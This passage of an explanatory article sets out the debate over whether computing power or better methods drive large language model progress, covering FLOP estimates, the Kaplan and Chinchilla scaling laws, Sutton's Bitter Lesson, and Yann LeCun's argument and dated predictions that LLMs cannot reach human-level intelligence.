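# Compute or architecture: what drives frontier AI progress, and Yann LeCun's case against large language models

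## What is being disputed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train mainly to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. These systems have improved fast since 2020, and researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from more computing power and data and how much came from better designs. They also disagree about whether an LLM can reach human-level intelligence at all.

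Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known researcher to argue that large language models have fundamental limits. He argues that predicting text is the wrong basis for intelligent machines, and that AI systems should learn to predict how the physical world changes.

### How a language model learns

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token covers about four characters of English on average. Training starts with pretraining. The network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, begin at random values. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token. The training software compares those probabilities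 with the actual next token, then works backwards through the network and adjusts every parameter to make that token slightly more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and multilingual text. To write, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again, which researchers call autoregressive generation.

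A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The task may be solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. For Llama 3, Meta avoided the more complex RL algorithms, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. In 2025 and 2026, however, RL with checkable rewards took most of the field's attention, according to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

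Nearly all leading LLMs use some version of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. The first, called attention, updates each token's vector with information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the network computes for each text how much to use from each one. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the vector at "was" can draw mostly on "dog". The second step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers in each vector. During training, a transformer can process all positions in a text at once, while the recurrent networks before it had to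 process them in order. This suits chips built to do many multiplications in parallel, which is one reason it is hard to separate the effect of a new design from the effect of more computing power.

### Counting compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. For pretraining, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

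C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4.

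The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10²³, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. The close match is only limited evidence that the rule is accurate, since developers often use the same rule to produce their figures. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls it "the common approximation".

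Many newer models are mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. For these models, N has to count only the parameters that are active for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule this way to Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With 17 trillion training tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would make the figure about thirty times too high.

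Most leading developers no longer publish N or D. For their models, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates compute from hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed that real training runs achieve, typically 30 to 50%. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the best estimates should be right within a factor of 3, but those marked speculative, including the one for GPT-4, only within a factor of about 31. The data cover such a wide range that the trend is visible despite errors of this size. Epoch AI puts the original transformer of 2017 at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The highest estimate in the database, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than a hundred million times as much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the current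 growth rate for frontier language models as about fivefold a year. However, a factor of 31 is too large an error for dividing the credit between two particular recent models, and about half of the database's notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

### Measuring improvement

The usual measure of how well pretraining went is the loss, which is low when the model predicts text well. Suppose the text is "dogs chase cats" and each word is one token. A model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "chase" 0.25 after "dogs", and "cats" 0.5 after "dogs chase". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, 1.46, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. If the model gave "cats" a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the loss would be 1.30. A loss of zero would require a probability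 of 1 for every word, and real text is never that predictable, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero.

Loss can also be read as a measure of compression. With logarithms to base 2, the three values in the example add up to 6.3 bits, which Greene explains is the least storage the text needs for anyone who has the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that we should therefore track progress on better compressors. OpenAI published its own numbers for 13 models along with the argument. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out for the purpose.

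*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the measure. First, loss depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. If another model cut "dogs chase cats" into two tokens and needed the same 6.3 bits, its average would be 3.2 bits per token against 2.1, although it predicted the text equally well. Second, loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including RL, and the post considers that at least half of the picture. A model can therefore get much better at solving problems while its pretraining loss stays the same.

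Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain to put better methods and more compute on the same scale, which neither loss nor test scores do. It is the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2 × 10²³, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), where they applied it to techniques that developers add after pretraining. They look for a smaller model with the technique that beats a larger model without it, choosing models that are otherwise as similar as possible. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

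The gain can vary with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Some improvements have the same gain at every scale. Others are scale-dependent, including some that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes as bringing little benefit, or even doing harm, until compute is large. Suppose an improvement is worth a factor of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 10 at 10²⁵, and a laboratory adopts it while raising its budget from the first figure to the second. The rise from 2 to 10 can defensibly be counted either as progress in algorithms or as an effect of compute, so an estimate of how much progress came from algorithms will depend on which option its makers chose.

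Data raises a similar difficulty. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta increased its training data from 1.8 trillion to about 15 trillion tokens and filtered it more carefully. The compute figure reflects the extra tokens but not the better filtering, and studies differ on whether to call the filtering algorithmic progress.

### Three meanings of "architecture"

In the narrow sense, architecture is the structure of the network, such as how many layers it has, how wide they are, and whether it uses attention or something else. Kaplan and colleagues tested part of this in 2020. They held the number of parameters fixed and changed the proportions, and a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is good evidence that the shape of a transformer matters little, at least up to about 1.5 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how transformers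 compare with other designs, because both networks were transformers.

People also say "architecture" when they mean the whole training recipe, which includes the rule for adjusting parameters, the size of the adjustments at each stage, the split of the budget between a bigger model and more text, the choice of data, and post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* treats the architecture and the pretraining recipe as separate, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* groups changes to the network's structure and changes to the recipe under "algorithm". So when a study measures a large contribution from algorithms, changes to the network's structure may account for much of it or almost none.

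In its broadest use, "architecture" means the basic approach, which covers what the system learns to predict and what it does with the predictions. An LLM predicts tokens. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts abstract representations of a scene or a text. Approach and wiring can vary independently. Engineers can replace most of a model's attention layers with recurrent ones and still have a next-token predictor, and they can train a transformer to predict the missing parts of a video.

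Many of these disagreements disappear once people separate the two meanings of "architecture". A person can consistently believe that layer counts hardly matter and that AI needs machines that predict something other than text. LeCun's claim is about the basic approach, so a table of transformer variants with nearly equal losses is not evidence against it.

### Why neither answer settles the other

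Llama 3 shows why explaining past progress does not settle what the limits of LLMs are. Meta used almost 50 times as much compute to train its largest Llama 3 model as its largest Llama 2 model, kept nearly the same architecture, and attributes the improvement mainly to better data and larger scale. Even if the same were true of every LLM since 2017, LeCun could accept that history and keep his argument, because a method can improve steadily with scale and still level off below human ability, or keep failing at whatever text does not teach. A long record of gains makes further gains more likely, but it does not show where they will stop.

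If LeCun is wrong and an LLM reaches human level, it would still be unclear whether to credit compute or the recipe and data. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. That is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, although the largest Claude models may have used more. There would be a strong case for crediting the recipe and data if the first human-level LLM used about that much compute, and for crediting compute if it took a training run a hundred times larger.

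The Claude figures are also evidence against inferring that language models are a dead end from the claim that compute is not the main driver of progress, an inference that is tempting to critics of LLMs. Better recipes that save compute are improvements to language models, so someone can think raw compute is overrated and still expect an LLM to reach human level.

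## The case that compute drives progress

The argument that computing power drives progress in AI is older than large language models. Its best-known version is a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who drew the lesson from the field's history. A year later, researchers at OpenAI added measurements that made the argument useful for planning.

### The Bitter Lesson

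In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Such methods do not depend on what people know about a particular problem, and they keep improving as computing power grows. Sutton names two kinds that seem to improve without limit: search, which tries out many possible moves or solutions, and learning, which adjusts a system from data or experience.

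The essay has four main examples. Most computer chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, the same happened in Go, where researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, and programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves overtook them. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features. The networks' main assumption about images is that the same small filter is useful at every position.

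Sutton attributes the pattern to the short length of research projects. Over the few years a project lasts, the available computing power looks fixed, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to get better results. Over a longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, but the hand-built systems level off, and their complexity often makes it harder for them to use the extra computing power.

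Sutton chose these four cases and did not count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. Each case also involved a change of method. A faster computer would not have turned a speech recogniser built on rules about the vocal tract into a statistical one. The history is therefore good evidence about which ideas to prefer, but much weaker evidence that ideas matter little. Sutton doesn't claim that they matter little. He writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice time spent on one is taken from the other. He was also not defending large language models in the essay, and he later criticised them.

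### The scaling laws

Sutton gave no way to calculate how much improvement a given amount of compute would buy. Kaplan and colleagues did this for language models in 2020. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, guided the project. The team trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a simple formula for each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. For model size, with N as the number of parameters, the formula was:

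L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%, whether the model grows from 10 million to 20 million or from 500 million to a billion. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times more compute, divided well between model size and data, lowers the loss by 11%.

The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of bending. A laboratory planning an expensive training run could therefore train a series of small models, fit the line and estimate what a much larger model would achieve. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules in detail. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the formulas held, which made it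 hard to know where the formulas would stop being reliable.

The transformer's shape hardly mattered, as the comparison of 6 wide layers with 48 narrower ones suggests. The loss stayed within a few percent when the team varied the ratio of width to depth across a 40-fold range, and when it varied the number of attention heads, which are the parallel copies of the attention step in each layer. Only networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions departed clearly from the trend. Even a few percent is significant, because by the team's formula, making up for a 3% higher loss takes about 1.8 times as much compute. But that increase is small compared with the increases of a hundredfold or more that separate generations of models.

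The type of network mattered more than its shape. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens.

### How to spend a larger budget

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 recommendation to spend most of any extra compute on model size was wrong. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice, and for the next two years they trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

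In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. Developers reduce it gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss only near the end of that schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached. This distorted their comparison of model size with data. Many of their models were also very small, and the trend turned out to curve slightly at larger sizes.

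To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with about the same compute. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula with three terms:

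L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083 and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163. Adding the floor gives a loss of 1.937. Compute is proportional to N × D, so ten times the compute lets both grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls by 0.072, or 3.7%, to 1.865. The 2020 formula would have given an 11% reduction because it has no floor, whereas the floor here makes up nearly nine-tenths of Chinchilla's loss.

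These constants needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original fitting software had stopped too early, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed, and the paper had rounded the constants enough to make the fit visibly worse. Running the example with both sets of constants gives these losses:

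| Compute and how it is spent | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times more, split evenly | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 10 times more, all of it on text | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| 100 times more, split evenly | 1.814 | 1.886 |

Under the published constants, keeping the model at 70 billion parameters and using all the extra compute to train on more text works better than splitting it evenly between model size and text, which contradicts the paper's main advice. The corrected constants remove the contradiction. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the published constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays almost the same at every budget because the exponents a and b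 are nearly equal, so the effects of a change in compute on the two terms almost cancel.

The equal-growth rule still holds after the correction, and the gain is of a similar size, although it fell from 0.072 to 0.053. The floor, E, is much less certain, because its two estimates differ by about 0.12, which is more than the benefit of ten times more compute in either column. The formula therefore predicts the next training run well but gives a poor estimate of how much improvement is left.

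### How fast compute has grown

A gain of a few percent for ten times the compute matters because compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which means it grows tenfold in about 17 months. The growth rate depends on the end points chosen. From GPT-3 in 2020 to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, compute grew about 3,000-fold, or between three and four times a year. This rate is probably lower in part because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

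Sutton's argument rests on computation getting cheaper, but that accounts for only part of this growth. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, calculates what a much larger training run would require. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The H100, the standard chip when the article appeared, was about three times as good, so a training run a hundred times larger would need around 800,000 H100s running for months. Better chips provide a factor of three, and companies have to buy more chips to get the rest. The recent growth therefore depends on spending decisions, which companies can reverse, as well as on better technology.

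Making models a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible but would still need about fivefold annual growth, and You expected no further pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, comes close to that a year early, though it probably includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

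### The view in 2026

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that most techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence of one trained predictor, although from a distance modern AI can look like ordinary software, with a separate technique for each capability. This is close to Sutton's lesson, since a general learning method produces most of the capability and the specialised methods depend on it.

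Strictly, Pachocki's claim is about how well a model predicts, and more compute is only one way to improve that. OpenAI's chart, published with the argument, shows loss by date. Cotra and Denain point out that the loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, but a chart by date cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would be a far better test of the compute view, because models trained with better methods would fall below the line for older models.

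Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, is more guarded. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he shares the objection that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Shrinking returns

Under a power law with a small exponent, each further unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, as the table shows. With the published constants, the first tenfold increase takes nine extra Chinchilla budgets of compute and lowers the loss by 0.072. The next takes ninety more and lowers it by 0.051, so each unit of compute lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much. Kaplan and colleagues stated in 2020 that returns diminish with scale.

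Supporters of the compute view accept this but reply that compute grows exponentially. If it rises fivefold every year, the loss keeps falling at a fairly steady pace, even though each improvement costs far more than the last. This holds as long as the growth continues, so progress from scale would slow soon after spending did. You's figures suggest that spending cannot keep growing at this rate for many more years.

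They also reply that the number to look at is the loss above the floor, not total loss, because no model can get below the floor. Ten times more compute cuts this distance by 29% with the published constants and by 34% with the corrected ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small reduction in it could greatly improve what a model can do. But nobody knows where the floor is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss to set common limits on AI development.

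Past predictions of where the trend would end have been unreliable. Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their formulas would contradict each other at about 10⁴ petaflop-days (9 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance around that point. The compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a thousand times higher, and OpenAI's loss was still falling. The contradiction came largely from Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation to increase data slowly, which Hoffmann and colleagues showed was a mistake.

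### Lower loss and new abilities

Even if compute reliably lowers loss, lower loss might not bring the abilities that people care about. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models, trained only on web pages, also improved at predicting books and Wikipedia, and at nearly the same rate. This is somewhat reassuring, but it only concerns prediction. The researchers called for work on whether lower loss also leads to better results on real tasks, and warned that abilities could change suddenly even while loss falls smoothly.

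A modest improvement at each step of a long task can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, which is a reason to expect sudden changes. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%.

Chinchilla can be compared directly with Gopher because it had lower loss for about the same compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. One of those four was college mathematics, where Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. Lower loss went with broad improvement but did not guarantee improvement in any one subject, and in 2022 it had not yet produced much mathematical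 ability.

By 2026, lower loss had led to new capabilities, or at least coincided with them. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's test data was about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed out in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The scaling laws therefore support the prediction that a larger model will be more capable, but they give very little idea of what it will be able to do.

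Pretraining loss also doesn't capture a large part of recent progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. Ivanov is not sure the result holds for the leading closed models. If it does, pretraining loss doesn't reflect about half of their improvement either.

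This weakens the scaling laws more than it weakens Sutton's lesson, because reinforcement learning is a general learning method and companies now spend a great deal of compute on it. Supporters can fairly say that compute still drives progress and that more of it now goes into a later stage of training. But the formulas of 2020 and 2022 do not cover that stage, so supporters no longer have the precise forecasts that made the claim convincing for pretraining.

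### What the view leaves to ideas

Most people who hold this view accept that ideas matter, and their own best evidence supports this. The Chinchilla result was an idea about how to divide a compute budget. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. DeepMind achieved this improvement with almost no extra compute, and it is about half as large as the improvement from ten times more compute. In small-scale experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that better data and better model recipes had each made training several times more efficient since 2019. Pachocki also thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

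Compute without good methods can also produce disappointing results. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result".

The more defensible version of the view is that compute limits how quickly researchers can find good ideas. According to You, AI companies use much of their compute to test which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, says such experiments are essential before a company commits to a large run. A laboratory with more chips can test more recipes, and at closer to full size, where some improvements first show their value. If so, a share of what looks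 like algorithmic progress would also depend on compute, and a laboratory with excellent researchers but few chips would fall behind in algorithms as well as scale.

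## LeCun's case that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence

LeCun thinks LLMs learn from the wrong kind of data and reach their answers in the wrong way, so a larger model of the same kind, trained with more compute, would have the same faults. He made this case for years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building LLMs, and now makes it as head of a company trying to build an alternative.

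### From a position paper to a company

LeCun criticised language models before ChatGPT existed. In October 2020 he compared scaling up models such as GPT-3 to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. In August 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in the essay *AI and the Limits of Language* that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence.

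He set out his alternative the same year, 2022, in the position paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". In the abstract, which Benzon reproduces in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and how they could learn to reason and plan. According to *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a summary from that August, he wanted machines to learn to predict and act largely by watching, to plan in a way that fits how neural networks learn, and to represent actions at several levels of detail, from a whole journey down to a single step. In an interview for ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, LeCun compared the paper to saying "we need to build rockets" and giving only the basic principles.

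LeCun kept criticizing LLMs after ChatGPT came out that November. In a February 2023 post, he called them useful as writing aids and not much more, because they react to a prompt without planning or reasoning. That spring he added the mathematical objection that if each token has a small chance of being wrong, a long answer is very likely to go wrong somewhere. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page that collects his posts, records this objection. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. He repeated this line at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

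Two months later he confirmed that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. Meta was then turning towards more powerful LLM-based models under a new chief AI officer (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). In December 2025 LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health technology company Nabla, is chief executive. The company sought about €500 million, and in March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. It does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

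The investment shows that some investors consider the idea worth funding, but it is not evidence that the idea works. It also gives LeCun a financial interest in LLMs falling short. But he was making the same argument when his employer had the opposite interest, so his financial interest does not explain his view.

LeCun's language became blunter in 2026. In a January interview, summarised in NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), he said the industry was heading for a "dead end". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience there on 1 April that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and called that expectation "complete BS". He was milder at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports his view there that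 LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence.

### What changed

LeCun's assessment of AI has changed most clearly on mathematics. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), an attendee's notes on a May 2023 lecture, lists reasoning, planning and arithmetic among the things LLMs are bad at. A year later, in a Financial Times interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*, LeCun said that LLMs had a very limited understanding of logic and "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". By October 2026, he was using mathematics as an example of what AI does well. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he told a press event in Seoul that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with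 chores that a ten-year-old can do without training.

According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report of the same event, LeCun said that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. This exception is large, because if LLMs can go beyond existing knowledge in two demanding fields, next-token prediction does not confine a model to repeating its training text. LeCun had already praised LLMs for programming in the Northeastern notes, where he recommends them for generating code and expects them to revolutionise software engineering.

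He also softened his criticism of LLMs' safety. In the Harvard slides he wrote that LLMs cannot be made non-toxic and are not controllable. In Seoul he argued against slowing AI development, partly on the grounds that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He had acknowledged in 2023 that human feedback could reduce bad answers without eliminating them, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they support very different conclusions about how serious the problem is.

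LeCun has argued since 2022 that machines need to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. His emphasis has moved from the errors LLMs make in text, which have become less common, to the physical world, where AI still does badly.

### What LeCun grants and what he denies

In a talk to robotics researchers on 12 November 2026, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence (Chinese text in 网易, *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上*, 2026). He objects to the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised.

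LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to deal with situations one has not trained for. In a September 2026 keynote to computer vision researchers, published in Chinese by 雷峰网 as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he proposed measuring how quickly a system learns a new task, ideally without practice, and how wide a range of tasks it can learn this way. In his view, a system that does well only because developers trained it for the task is applying a recipe.

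By that standard he places current AI below animals as well as people. In the keynote he cites a house cat, which can bounce off a wall and the furniture to reach the top of a tall cupboard. Engineers can build robots strong and agile enough to make the jump, but not clever enough to work out how. He also notes that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas companies with billions of hours of recorded driving have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

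These comparisons show a gap, but they don't show that LLMs cause it, since no other approach, including LeCun's, has produced the household robot either. The driving example counts only the 20 hours of practice, which, as LeCun himself points out, come after 17 years of learning how the world works. Pretraining gives an LLM a comparable head start with text, and a pretrained model can do many new written tasks from an instruction or a few examples. So by LeCun's own measure, LLMs have some intelligence within text, and the dispute is about how far it extends.

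### The predictions

LeCun has made claims of several different strengths. The broadest is that the LLM approach as a whole is a dead end. A much narrower one appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), which reports an interview in which he supported it by comparing the amount of text on the internet with what a four-year-old has seen. These are the statements that come closest to being testable:

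| When and where | Wording | What would refute it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Northeastern University | "the shelf life of auto-regressive LLMs is very short", put at about five years | Autoregressive LLMs still in wide use after mid-2028 | *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* |
| March 2024, Harvard | "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." | A reliably factual autoregressive LLM, though he set no threshold | LeCun |
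| 2025, Big Technology podcast | "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" | Human-level AI from scaling alone | Smith |
| April 2026, Brown University | Within five years, at best "on a good path towards human intelligence — but not yet at human intelligence" | Human-level AI of any kind before April 2031 | Brown University |
| November 2026, interview | Training on text alone can never produce human-level AI (translated from Chinese) | A human-level model trained only on text | IT之家 |

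Only two of these have deadlines. The first looks unlikely to come true. With about a year and a half left, nearly all leading AI products still run on autoregressive LLMs, and a replacement would have to arrive and spread very quickly. But the wording comes from an attendee, and LeCun may have put it more carefully. The Brown forecast is the most useful because it has a date and applies to every approach, including LeCun's own. The two claims about human-level AI are easier to defend because they are limited to "just" scaling and text "alone", and developers already do more than scale and train on more than text.

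### Symbols and signals

LeCun has two main arguments for why LLMs should fall short. One concerns the kind of data that next-token prediction can handle.

Text consists of discrete tokens from a fixed list, so an LLM can easily handle uncertainty about the next one by giving every token on the list a probability. After "the dog chased the", for example, it can give "cat" 30%, "ball" 10% and every other token a smaller share.

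Video has no such list. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits, so no network can assign a separate probability to each one. A simple alternative is to have the network output a single predicted frame and train it to minimise the squared difference from the real one. This fails when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball is about to hit a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. Take a pixel that will be 1 if the ball goes left and 0 if it goes right. If the network predicts p, its expected error is

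½(1 − p)² + ½p²

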